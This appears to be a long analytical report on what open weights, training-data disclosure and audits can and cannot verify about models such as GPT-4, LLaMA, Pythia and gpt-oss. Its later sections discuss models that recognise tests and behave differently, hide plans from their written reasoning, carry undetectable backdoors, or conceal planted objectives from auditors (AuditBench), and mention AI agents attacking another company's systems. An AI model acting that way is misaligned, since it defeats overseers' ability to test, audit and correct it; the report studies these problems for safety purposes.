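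Li and colleagues thought their results suggested that a model can represent what is true even when its output is false. That would matter a great deal for alignment, because developers would want to know when a model's output contradicted what it represented as true. The evidence is suggestive, but the classifiers learned from answers that people had already labelled true or false. A pattern that separates common misconceptions from facts might not separate honest from dishonest statements about, say, what the model will do next.

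The researchers said that their questions did not cover every meaning of "truth", that the method was nowhere near enough to ensure truthful answers, and that they did not claim to understand what the shift did inside the network. About a third of Alpaca's answers were still false afterwards. Adjusting a model's activations to make it more truthful on a test is useful, but it does not verify that the model is truthful.

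### Was LLaMA a fair test?

One reason to doubt that LLaMA shows what would have happened with GPT-4 is that LLaMA was only a base model. Meta had not trained it to refuse harmful requests and did not claim that it was aligned, so outsiders had no such claim to verify. Touvron and colleagues reported that the largest model's errors reflected stereotypes about gender and occupation, and that their tests were not sufficient to fully understand the risks.

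LLaMA was also much weaker than GPT-4. Its largest version scored 63.4% on MMLU, compared with GPT-4's 86.4%. Both research teams worked mainly with the smallest version, which scored 35.1% on the same test, where guessing gives 25%. It isn't clear how this affects the comparison. A smaller network should be easier to study, so difficulty with LLaMA suggests more difficulty with GPT-4. But a network that does a task badly may have no clean procedure for researchers to find, which is why Wu's team needed a task that Alpaca could do fairly well.

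Outsiders had LLaMA's weights but not its training data, so the case is weak evidence of what they could have done with both. The two experiments also appeared within about four months of the release, and new methods take longer than that to develop. More time has not removed the difficulty, however. Researchers still have LLaMA's weights in 2026, and interpretability methods only partly explain large models.

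Other releases make up for some of these weaknesses:

| | LLaMA | Pythia | Llama 2-Chat | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | February 2023 | April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2025 |
| Weights in the largest version | 65 billion | 12 billion | 70 billion | 117 billion |
| Who could get them | Approved researchers, until the leak | Anyone | Anyone who accepted the licence | Anyone |
| Training text | Sources and shares listed | Published | Described in general terms | Described in general terms |
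| Copies saved during training | Withheld | Published | Withheld | Withheld |
| Safety training | No | No | Yes | Yes |

### Llama 2-Chat, which had safety training

Meta released Llama 2-Chat in July 2023 and allowed companies as well as researchers to use it. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) described the model's later training in detail. This training began with 27,540 examples of good answers. Meta then collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in which people chose the better of two model answers. The team used these to train two reward models, which are networks that predict people's choices. One scored answers for helpfulness and the other for safety, and the chat model learned to produce answers with high scores.

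This kind of training is indirect, because the chat model was learning to satisfy an approximation of what Meta's raters preferred. On a test set of Meta's own safety comparisons, the safety reward model matched people's choices 64.5% of the time. The figure was 94.3% when people thought one answer was significantly better, but only 55.3% when they saw almost no difference. Errors matter less in the close cases, but even a chat model that had learned to satisfy the reward model perfectly might not do what Meta intended.

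Even with the weights, the data and the full training record, Meta did not claim to have verified that the model was safe in general. It had people judge the model's answers to about 2,000 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, and cautioned that their standards were likely to favour its own model. It held back a version with 34 billion weights because it had not had enough time to look for faults. Meta said its testing had been in English and "could not" cover all scenarios. It told developers to test the model again for each intended use.

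Outsiders could repeat that sort of testing. Because Meta had also released the base model, they could subtract one set of weights from the other and see exactly how much the later training had changed each number. But the result would be another list of billions of numbers, and they would still have to work out what the changes did. Open weights also let people remove much of a model's safety training with further training.

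Llama 2's weights were easier to get than LLaMA's, but Meta disclosed less about the training data. It published no table of sources this time and described the text only as a new mix of publicly available data, without data from Meta's own products. This made it harder for researchers to trace the model's behaviour to its training text.

### Pythia, whose data anyone could inspect

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had released Pythia, a set of language models, in April to make that kind of research possible. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights. They trained each size once on the Pile, a public collection of text, and once on a copy with most of the duplicate documents removed. They published all 16 models, the training code, the text in the exact order the models had processed it, and 154 copies of each model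 saved at different points in training.

With these materials, outsiders can check claims about how a model was trained, which LLaMA's weights alone could not confirm. A sceptic can load one saved copy of the model, run the next 1,000 steps of training on the published text, and see whether the result closely matches the next saved copy. Each stretch is less than 1% of the full training run, so the sceptic can test a few at random without repeating the whole run.

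Pythia also makes it possible to test what causes a behaviour. Meta's researchers had said they expected LLaMA's biases to come from CommonCrawl, but outsiders could not test this without the data. Biderman and colleagues ran such a test on gender bias. For four sizes of model, they took a copy saved shortly before the end of training and repeated the last 7% of the run with the same text in the same order, except that feminine pronouns replaced masculine ones. In a test that asked which person a pronoun referred to, all four models relied less on stereotypes about occupations, and the largest went from favouring the stereotyped answer to favouring the opposite one. The models became only slightly worse at predicting text.

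Since only the pronouns had changed, the experiment is strong evidence that the pronouns affected the bias. The measurements are less reliable, because the researchers had to adapt tests that others had designed for different kinds of model, and one test's results fluctuated during training.

In another experiment, the researchers found that memorised passages were spread evenly through training, although they had suspected that a model would be more likely to memorise text it processed late. They gave the models the first 32 tokens of each training passage and counted how often a model continued with exactly the next 32. The result means that a developer cannot prevent memorisation by putting sensitive text at the beginning or end of training.

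A third study, on arithmetic and trivia questions, found that the larger models came to do better on numbers and names that were common in the training text, but only after about 45% of training. The smaller models largely lacked this pattern, and nobody could have discovered it from the finished weights alone.

All three studies link training text to behaviour, but none explains the computation in between. The pronoun experiment shows what can shift a bias, but not how the network represents it or whether the bias will appear in situations the tests don't cover. Pythia was a set of small base models and, like LLaMA, had no safety training to verify. None of the four releases in the table combined published data with safety training.

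### gpt-oss, OpenAI's own release

In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. Two of the objections to LLaMA don't apply to these models, because OpenAI had given them safety training and the larger one was no weaker than GPT-4 on standard tests. OpenAI reported that the larger model scored about 90% on MMLU, but the comparison with GPT-4 is uneven because gpt-oss can write out its reasoning before it answers.

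Outsiders could immediately check facts about gpt-oss that OpenAI had refused to give for GPT-4. Anyone can confirm from the file that the larger model has 117 billion weights and 36 layers. Outsiders could also run the published tests, record activations, and train altered versions to see what harmful abilities might emerge.

Outsiders could not confirm how OpenAI had made the models. OpenAI said it had filtered some material about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons out of the training text, but did not release that text. A tester can ask the model about these subjects, but a failure to answer correctly is only weak evidence of filtering, because the model may have failed to learn something in its data or may have learned to refuse.

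OpenAI also said that it had not directly trained the written reasoning to look good. This matters for alignment because a model penalised for writing down a plan to deceive someone may learn to leave the plan out of its reasoning and carry it out anyway. The reasoning is better evidence about the model if OpenAI's statement is true. People with the weights can read as much of the reasoning as they like, but they have to take OpenAI's word for how it trained the reasoning, because they can't work that out from the weights.

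Having the weights also did not enable anyone to verify that gpt-oss would behave as intended in situations nobody had tried. No published study appears to have done this for Llama 2-Chat either. These two models are better evidence than LLaMA that access to weights is not enough to verify alignment, because both had safety training for outsiders to examine. LLaMA is good evidence that such access is not enough to verify claims about where training data came from, since people who had every weight still relied on Meta's description of the data.

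Releasing weights is still useful, because Wu's team could not have established which procedure Alpaca was using just by asking it about prices.

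## What would publishing GPT-4's design and training data have settled?

OpenAI could have published how it made GPT-4 without releasing the model's weights. That would have answered many questions about the model's origins and helped outsiders choose better tests of its behaviour. How much it would have settled depends on what OpenAI published.

### Size and architecture

If OpenAI had stated the number of weights and the layout of the network, outsiders could have estimated how much memory GPT-4 needed and what it cost to run. They could also have judged how much of the improvement over GPT-3 came from making the model bigger. But they would have had to trust OpenAI's numbers, because they couldn't count the weights without access to the model.

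In mid-2023, many people came to believe they knew GPT-4's architecture, although OpenAI had not disclosed it. The programmer George Hotz speculated on a podcast that GPT-4 was a set of eight models with 220 billion weights each, or 1.76 trillion in all. VK's *The Truth Behind OpenAI's Silence On GPT-4* reported that Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the machine-learning software PyTorch, had confirmed this. But Chintala worked at Meta, not OpenAI, and had written only that he might have heard the same thing. In July, SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, published a more detailed account that gave a similar total, about 1.8 trillion weights, but described 16 parts instead of eight.

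Both rumours described a mixture of experts. In this kind of network, many layers contain several alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Most of the weights therefore go unused for any one token, which makes a very large model cheaper to run. VK wrote that each expert specialises in a field, but developers usually let training determine how the work is divided, and the division often doesn't match subjects that people would recognise.

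The SemiAnalysis figures were consistent with one another. The firm said that GPT-4 used about 280 billion parameters for each token and had trained on about 13 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, close to the firm's figure of 2.15 × 10²⁵. This agreement is limited evidence that the figures were accurate, because anyone who knew the rule could have made up numbers to fit it. Better support came in March 2024, when Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, told an audience that OpenAI's most advanced model had about 1.8 trillion parameters. OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed any of these figures.

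Many people believed the rumours about GPT-4's design. VK used them to explain OpenAI's running costs and chip shortage, and suggested that the design might reduce the model's tendency to make things up. But anyone could already measure how often GPT-4 made things up without knowing how many expert networks it had. Accepting that it had 1.8 trillion parameters didn't help anyone predict how it would behave in untested situations either.

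Knowing the figure for certain would not have helped either. OpenAI's system card includes harmful answers from an early version of GPT-4. The released version refused the same requests, though as far as anyone knows it had the same architecture. If two models can share a design and behave so differently, no one can predict a model's behaviour from its design alone.

### Computing power and energy

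If OpenAI had published the total computing power it used to train GPT-4, readers could have put absolute figures on the chart of its loss forecast, which shows only fractions of that total. The figure would also have settled whether GPT-4 crosses a threshold in the European Union's AI Act, which came into force in 2024. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the SemiAnalysis estimate for GPT-4 is about twice that. But crossing the threshold only gives regulators a reason to examine a model, and they can infer little from it about what they will find.

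Energy use takes only a little more information. Meta trained its largest LLaMA model for 1,022,362 chip-hours on chips that draw up to 400 watts, and it added 10% for cooling and other overheads:

1,022,362 × 0.4 kW × 1.1 ≈ 450,000 kWh

Multiplying the energy used in training by the carbon emitted per kilowatt-hour gives an estimate of the emissions. By publishing these figures for GPT-4, OpenAI could have answered Luccioni's objection about emissions from training. An auditor could have checked the figures against electricity meters and Microsoft's bills.

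### Was a particular article in the training data?

If OpenAI had published GPT-4's training data, a reporter could have checked whether the model was trained on an article she published in 2019. She could have searched the data for a sentence that nobody else is likely to have written. The search could have gone wrong in only a few ways, and she could have checked for each. If she found the sentence, she could have read the surrounding text in case another site had merely quoted her. If she didn't, she could have tried other sentences, because programs that collect web pages sometimes cut or garble text.

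She would also need to know which parts of the data OpenAI had used. The largest source for GPT-3 contained about 410 billion tokens of filtered web pages, but OpenAI trained the model on only about 180 billion of them, so a page in that collection had roughly a 44% chance of being used. EleutherAI removed this doubt for its Pythia models by publishing the training text in the order the models processed it.

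Without the data, the reporter can give GPT-4 her opening paragraph and ask it to continue. If it produces the next hundred words exactly, and it had no way to look them up on the web, the article or a copy of it was almost certainly in the data. But if it produces something else, she learns very little. Say she starts out thinking the chance is 50%, and say the model can recite 1% of the articles it trained on and none of the others. After a failed attempt, the chance that her article was in the data is

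(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.497

so it has gone from 50% to 49.7%.

She could instead test whether the model recognises her article, by asking it to pick the original text out of several paraphrases. *Did GPT-4o Train on O’Reilly Books?* reports that GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, scored 82% on this kind of test with paywalled technical books, where guessing would score 50%. But GPT-4o also scored as high as 78% on paragraphs published after its training data ended, which it could not have seen. Newer models are good at telling human writing from machine-made paraphrases, and a high score may reflect only that ability.

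Searching a model's training data can give a very different result from sampling its outputs, as the copyright case that *The New York Times* and other newspapers brought against OpenAI shows. In October 2026, OpenAI told the court that its expert had found 24 instances of word-for-word copying in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The newspapers' lawyers, who had searched the training data two years earlier, said they had found millions of their clients' works in three weeks.

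Both numbers could be right. Few people ask ChatGPT to recite old news, and the model can recite only a small part of what it learned from. OpenAI had also added a filter to stop it from reproducing protected text. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 a judge ordered the company to hand over 88 million outputs from before it introduced the filter. The rate of copying in conversations helps show how much harm the newspapers suffered, but it is very weak evidence of what was in the training data.

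### What the newspapers' lawyers could inspect

The two sides agreed on terms for searching the training data, and a judge approved them in the *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2024). The lawyers and their experts had to give five days' notice and go to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco or another place the company chose. They worked on a secured laptop in a secure room, without phones or storage devices, and OpenAI's staff could watch from outside. Each visitor had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

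The inspectors could run automated searches around the clock and, with OpenAI's approval, install their own software. They could record how many matches they found and in which files, but could not copy the text into their notes. For court filings, they could request printouts of limited portions, and OpenAI could object to requests it thought excessive. The material was for "attorneys' eyes only", so even the reporters whose articles the lawyers found had no right to see it.

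Tobitt (2024), in *‘Millions’ of NYT and NY Daily News stories taken by OpenAI*, reported that the newspapers' team had spent the equivalent of 27 days working through several hundred terabytes of data and was "nowhere near done". The newspapers complained of repeated technical failures, which OpenAI blamed on badly written searches. They asked the court to make OpenAI "identify and admit" which of their works it had used for each model from GPT-1 to GPT-4o. OpenAI objected that this amounted to almost 500 million separate requests.

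Two years later, the main legal question remains open. In September 2026, both sides asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule without a trial on whether training on copyrighted work is "fair use", which American law permits without payment. The publishers say the case involves 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). On 6 November the judge accepted 56 briefs from outside groups, and five days later Hendrix wrote that the judge would take up the question soon (2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The public may not learn much about the data from his ruling, since he could decide whether the training was lawful without listing what the data included.

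### Can training text explain a model's answers?

Many people hoped that the training data would explain a model's behaviour, including its biases. Researchers can test this hope on the OLMo models, because the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes their training text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool that matches a model's answer to that text, which runs to trillions of tokens.

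OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in the training text, then shows the user documents that contain them. It is fast because its makers have already sorted every position in the text by the words that follow, like dictionary entries. A computer can then find a phrase by repeatedly halving the list, which takes only about 42 steps even with four trillion entries.

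A match does not prove that the document caused the answer. Suppose a model writes that water boils at a lower temperature high in the mountains, and OLMoTrace finds the same sentence in a hiking guide. Thousands of other documents probably state the same fact in different words, so deleting the guide and retraining the model probably wouldn't change the answer. The documents that contributed most to the model learning this fact might not share any phrase with its answer.

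OLMoTrace can also miss a true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code after renaming the variables, which changes the words but not what the code does. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contained a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it did much worse than another method because each new name interrupted the match.

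To show that a document caused an output, researchers have to estimate what the model would have done without it. *TRAK* (2023) describes a way to test methods that attempt this. Researchers train an existing model further on a set of short texts and pick out the facts it gets right only afterwards. Since something in those texts made the difference, they can check whether a method finds the right ones. Nobody can set up this comparison for GPT-4 with only a copy of its training data.

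Moral judgements are closer to what people mean by bias. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on an OLMo model's answers to moral questions in several languages. Of the text that matched the training data, 86% was in the model's written reasoning, 12% in its explanation, and only about 1% in the decision itself. This is presumably partly because a decision is only a few words long. But even someone with every training document and a good search tool could not simply look up where the judgement came from.

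If OpenAI had published GPT-4's training data, people would have found some biases sooner, mainly because they would have known what to test, as Schmidt argued. To show that particular documents had caused a bias, they would have had to change the text and repeat some of the training. EleutherAI could do this for its small models by repeating the last 7% of training. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, so repeating 7% of its training would have cost at least $7 million if costs were proportional. Outsiders would also have needed a copy of the model saved partway through training.

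### The record of training on human feedback

OpenAI described in general terms how it had used people's judgements to train GPT-4, but a full record would have included its instructions to the raters, the answers they compared, and their choices. With that record, outsiders could have checked how much feedback the company had used and how often raters disagreed.

The record of this later stage would also help critics assess GPT-4's exam scores. OpenAI's claim that it did no specific training for the exams covers this stage too, so critics could not fully check it with only the first-stage data. A researcher who shared Marcus's worry about users' experiments could also search the record for a puzzle she had given the model.

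Developers can show this kind of material to outsiders under controlled conditions. In March 2025, the same New York court's *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) set terms for the newspapers' lawyers to inspect data that Microsoft held from the later training of OpenAI's models. The terms were almost the same as those for inspecting OpenAI's own data.

Outsiders could use the record to guess at faults. For example, if raters usually preferred the more confident of two answers even when it was wrong, testers should check whether GPT-4 gives wrong answers confidently. But the record shows what the raters rewarded, which is not necessarily what the model learned. A model that gives true answers and one that gives whatever answers raters are likely to believe could earn the same rewards whenever the raters can't tell the difference.

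### Notices of changes, and repeating other people's studies

Until about 2020, the language models that scientists studied most, such as Google's BERT, came with open code and weights. Many researchers then switched to models they could use only through a company's service. In *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, a comment in *Nature Reviews Psychology*, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) warn that this switch threatens the reliability of psychological research. They want psychologists to prioritize open models and agree on standards for reporting how they used a model.

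Suppose a psychologist has GPT-4 rate 1,000 diary entries for sadness, and a colleague who repeats the exercise a year later gets an average eight points higher. OpenAI may have changed the model, the colleague may have made a mistake, or the difference may come from randomness in how the model chooses its words. The colleague can test the last explanation by running the ratings twice on the same day. If the two averages differ by only one point, randomness is unlikely to explain eight. But she can't decide between the other two explanations unless she knows whether the model has changed.

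A dated notice of every change would tell users when GPT-4 had changed. OpenAI gave programmers part of this information by letting them request a dated version of GPT-4 and keep using it until the company withdrew it. People who used the ChatGPT website got the current version. When many of them complained in 2023 that its answers had got worse, VK cited a release note in which OpenAI said it had "updated performance" on its free plan to serve more users. The note did not explain what the update involved, and it could not show whether GPT-4 had changed, because the free plan didn't include GPT-4.

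Even the best notice could not list every change in GPT-4's behaviour. OpenAI could report what it had done, such as further training or new hidden instructions, but it has no way to work out all the effects from the weights. A notice also would not let researchers rerun an old study on a version that OpenAI had withdrawn. For that, they would need a copy of the weights or a promise from the company to keep the old version running.

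Better reporting by scientists helps with a different part of the problem. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026) offers a common standard that a large group of researchers agreed on. Scientists who follow such a standard can record their prompts, settings and dates, but they can't report changes the company hasn't disclosed to them.

Repeating a study exactly also doesn't make it right. If the diaries had been published and GPT-4's training data included them along with other people's ratings of them, the model might partly be reproducing those ratings. A second researcher using the same version would get the same misleading result and would need the training data to discover why.

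### Could selected auditors have checked all this?

Defenders of secrecy can reply that OpenAI need not publish any of this, because a few trusted auditors could check it in confidence. They are largely right about some items. One competent person with access can count GPT-4's weights, read the electricity bills and find out whether the data included pirated books. If the public trusts that person, it gains little from seeing the bills itself. The newspapers' lawyers also searched the training data without publishing it.

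But the lawyers depended on OpenAI for the equipment. According to Yadav's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* (2024), the company's engineers erased the results on one of the two virtual machines it had provided in November 2024, and the newspapers had to redo weeks of work. OpenAI replies in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the newspapers had asked for the change that caused the loss, and that they lost only the folder structure on a temporary drive.

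A more serious dispute concerns whether OpenAI could search its own data. In July 2026, the newspapers asked the court to penalise the company. CNA's *New York Times-led group asks court to sanction OpenAI* reported that OpenAI had told the court it had no tools to search its data and chat logs for copyrighted material, but that one of its employees later testified that it had "performed multiple searches" for the newspapers' content. Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026) reported that OpenAI denied misrepresenting its abilities. The public can't easily judge who is right, because the published testimony is largely blacked out, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026) noted.

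The newspapers had strong reasons to investigate thoroughly and could ask a judge to intervene. The *Times* alone had spent at least $7.6 million on the case by November 2024. Auditors whom OpenAI had chosen and could replace would have had less reason to persist and no power to make the company answer.

Auditors who can't read the documents will also miss things. EleutherAI tested an arrangement in which an outside evaluator searched a dataset for dangerous biological material but saw only a summary of the results. A search for "influenza" found 57% of the documents already known to be dangerous, and about four in five of the documents it returned were not among them. A search for "subtilis", part of the name of a bacterium, found 79% of them. The researchers could calculate these error rates only because they knew in advance which documents to look for, and an auditor of GPT-4's data would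 not know that.

Above all, a small team of auditors can answer only the questions it thinks to ask. Every scientist who invents a test for GPT-4 needs to know whether something similar was in the training data, and no team could handle all those requests by hand. OpenAI could have offered a public search service that reported how many times a phrase appeared, without showing the text around it. The court allowed the newspapers' lawyers to record the same kind of count. Competitors would have learned something about OpenAI's sources, but far less than from a copy of the data. The auditors would then have checked that the service searched all of GPT-4's training data.

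### Item by item

The table assumes that whatever OpenAI published was true and complete, which someone would still have had to check.

| What OpenAI could have published | Claims people could then have checked | Claims that would have stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| Size and architecture | How much bigger GPT-4 was than GPT-3; whether the rumours were right; rough running costs | Why it gave a particular answer; whether it was aligned |
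| Computing power and energy | Whether it crossed a legal threshold; emissions from training | What abilities the computing power produced; how dangerous they were |
| Training data | Whether an article, book or exam question was included; which sources OpenAI used | Which documents caused an answer; whether a suspected bias appeared in the model's behaviour |
| Record of training on human feedback | What OpenAI told its raters; what they preferred; whether OpenAI trained on a particular user's experiment | Whether the model learned what the raters intended or only how to please them |
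| Notices of model changes | Whether two studies used the same version | Every effect of a change; the results of a study on a version that OpenAI had withdrawn |

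## Would complete access have been enough to verify alignment?

Complete access would not have been enough to verify that GPT-4 was aligned, because nobody has a method for ruling out faults in untested situations. If OpenAI had given an independent auditor the model's weights, its training data and a full record of the training, with as much time and computing power as she wanted, she could have checked nearly every claim about the model's provenance. She would also have found faults that the public missed.

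### What testing alone can show

Her simplest method would be to test the model and count its failures. Say it fails on a fraction p of the inputs people actually send, and she draws n of those inputs at random. The chance that she sees no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that would still give her a clean result 5% of the time, she solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the answer is about p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 clean trials, she can say with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than 0.03% of such inputs. If people then use the model 100 million times, a 0.03% failure rate would still mean 30,000 failures. To bring the limit down to one failure in 100 million uses, she would need about 300 million clean trials.

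The limit also depends on noticing every failure. If the people or programs marking the answers miss half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. This is a much bigger problem for subtle lies than for poison recipes, which are easier to notice.

The formula holds only if future inputs resemble the ones she tested, and users can change their inputs overnight. If a particular odd phrase made the model ignore its safety training, and one user in a billion would type it by chance, her 10,000 trials would almost certainly miss it. Once someone posted the phrase on a forum, thousands of people might try it the same day.

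OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes the aim as knowing how far to trust a model to "behave as intended across every situation it might encounter", but says that nobody can test this exhaustively. The company therefore relies on tests in more constrained settings and on observations of real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it was "very difficult" to make sure that results "actually tell us much" beyond the specific settings of the test.

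### Models that recognise a test

The 3/n limit also depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as it does in use. Suppose it recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those. Only 1,000 of the auditor's 10,000 trials are then evidence about ordinary use, so the real limit is 0.3%, ten times what she calculated. She may not know how many tests the model recognises, and if it recognises all of them, her trials set no limit at all.

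OpenAI recently studied models that often engage in "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about how someone is testing or scoring them. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. This is the reverse of what one might expect from a model that recognises a test, and OpenAI found it somewhat surprising. Its experiments suggest that the result depends partly on what a model thinks the test is about. For example, a model that takes a warning for part of a puzzle might try to get round it.

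Models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests could help a company choose between two models. But the auditor wants to know how often one model will fail, so she needs to know the size and direction of the gap between test results and real use. OpenAI could measure that gap because it had records of real use, which most outsiders don't have. Even those records only cover situations that have already come up.

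The problem was probably smaller for GPT-4 in 2023 than for later models. OpenAI says that more capable models are better at detecting artificial details, so a test that one generation can't distinguish from real use may be easy for the next to identify.

### What the weights and the training record add

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues made the best-known case for giving auditors more than query access. An auditor with the weights can search for failures by calculating how each small change to a prompt would affect the probability of a harmful answer, making the change that raises it most, and repeating the process. She can also train a copy of the model a little further to see whether this brings out behaviour that the original rarely shows. Records of how the developer built and tested the model help her decide where to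 look. Casper and colleagues argued that companies could allow all this without publishing anything, for example by having auditors work on the premises.

The timing of access matters too. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, complained in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that, until recently, outsiders often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. By then the company may have been using it internally for some time. Apollo gives the example of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face's systems. It arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it.

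These are good reasons to want access, but the small network that computes distances shows why a search with the weights can still fail. Suppose someone adds a third neuron, so that the network computes

output = |a − b| + max(0, a − 1,000)

The answer is now wrong whenever a is above 1,000. A person who can read the network will see this immediately. An auditor who can't read it might start at a = 50 and use the weights to calculate how the output responds to small changes in a. But at 50 the third neuron's sum is −950, so its activation is 0. It is still 0 at 51, so the calculation doesn't reveal the fault.

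She could do better by recording activations. If the third neuron stays at 0 through all her tests, she knows that the tests left part of the network unused, and she can look for inputs that activate it. Someone with only query access can't see this. Activations are a much weaker guide in a language model, because a great many neurons and features are rarely active, and a neuron that became active in her tests for one reason may have another role that the tests never triggered.

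A dishonest developer could make the search even harder. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that, under certain standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains some simple kinds of network can plant a backdoor that no feasible test will detect, even if the tester has the complete network and its training data.

### Fifty-six models with planted faults

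Researchers can measure how well auditing works by planting a fault in a model and having someone else look for it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this with teams of human auditors in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues noted that earlier work had produced only a handful of models with planted faults, too few to support general conclusions. They made 56 more.

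The researchers started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a Meta model with open weights, and trained each copy to have one of 14 bad habits. Some habits, such as flattery, showed up in many answers. Others, such as a secret political loyalty, might appear only in particular contexts. For each habit, they trained some copies on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents reporting that testers had observed the habit, an approach inspired by Marks's team. They then used one of two methods to train each copy not to reveal its habit when asked. This produced 56 models (14 habits × 2 ways of planting them × 2 ways of training against disclosure).

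The auditor was another language model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers told it that there was a planted habit to find. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on every model with every tool.

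| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a second AI writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| The model's guesses at what the user would write next, with the same help | 53.2% |
| The ability to write the start of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any one of those three techniques without the second AI | 34.5% to 35.0% |
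| Summaries of conversations from an automated testing program, Petri | 30.9% |
| Answers after a shift in activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools work by having the model do something other than its usual task of answering a user. A model that has learned not to disclose a habit in its answers may still show it when writing the user's side of a conversation or continuing a document.

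The tools that used activations did worse. Sparse autoencoders, which OpenAI had used to study GPT-4, gave little benefit. The honesty shift, which resembles the one Li's team had used to raise LLaMA's scores on TruthfulQA, made the auditor less successful than it was with chat alone. The activation tools did help with the easiest targets, the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On those, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%.

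This is less at odds with Casper's case for access than it first appears, because the three best tools also require more access than the public usually gets. The auditor has to control the exact text that the model receives, including the hidden markers that separate the user's words from the model's. A company can allow that without handing over the weights, so OpenAI could have offered it for GPT-4 to any researcher it trusted.

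The auditor may also have been the weak point. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce accurate evidence and still not help, because the auditor sometimes barely used the tool, failed to distinguish the evidence from noise, or never used it to form a guess. Human specialists with weeks to work might learn much more from a model's activations than Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

The auditor also lacked the training data, which would have made much of its work trivial, because anyone who could search those 40,000 documents would have found the habit described in plain English. An auditor with GPT-4's full training record would have had the same advantage if a developer had planted something clumsily.

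Nobody plants the faults that worry people most. If GPT-4 had learned to say whatever its raters would believe, its training data might not describe that habit anywhere, and investigators could not tell from the record of ratings whether it had learned it. AuditBench therefore probably makes hidden faults look easier to find with training data than they would be in GPT-4.

It also matters that the auditor knew there was something to find. Suppose an auditor of a real model starts out thinking that there is a 50% chance of a hidden fault like the planted ones. She uses a method that finds such faults 58% of the time and, generously, never raises a false alarm. If she finds nothing, the chance that the fault is there is still

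(0.5 × 0.42) / (0.5 × 0.42 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.30

Her audit has lowered the probability from 50% to 30%, which is useful but far from verification.

Repeating the audit would help less than one might hope, because auditors tend to miss the same faults again. With chat alone, the auditor found a habit concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. With Petri's summaries, it found the deference in 41 runs and the animal welfare habit in only 37. An auditor who knew which fault to look for could choose the right tool. The search in the experiment also had a natural end, since each model had one planted habit. An auditor who discovered that GPT-4 flatters its users would still not know what else may be wrong with it.

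### Drugs, employees and cars

A sensible objection is that people trust many things without examining how they work inside. Regulators approve drugs whose effects on the body scientists only partly understand, and companies hire accountants whose thinking they can't inspect. If trials and a good record are enough in those cases, it is unclear why GPT-4 should need more.

Drug trials rely on the same arithmetic. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, doctors can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. But a drug can't detect that it is being tested and act differently, as a language model might. The patients in a good trial also resemble those who will take the drug later, and human bodies will work the same way next year. People's uses for a language model are much more varied and change much faster, and the developer may replace the model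 every few months.

Even with those advantages, drug trials miss some side effects. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after millions of people had taken it, because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Regulators expect such surprises, so they keep collecting reports of side effects after approving a drug. Approval means that the known benefits outweigh the known risks for a stated use, which is a much narrower claim than saying a model is aligned.

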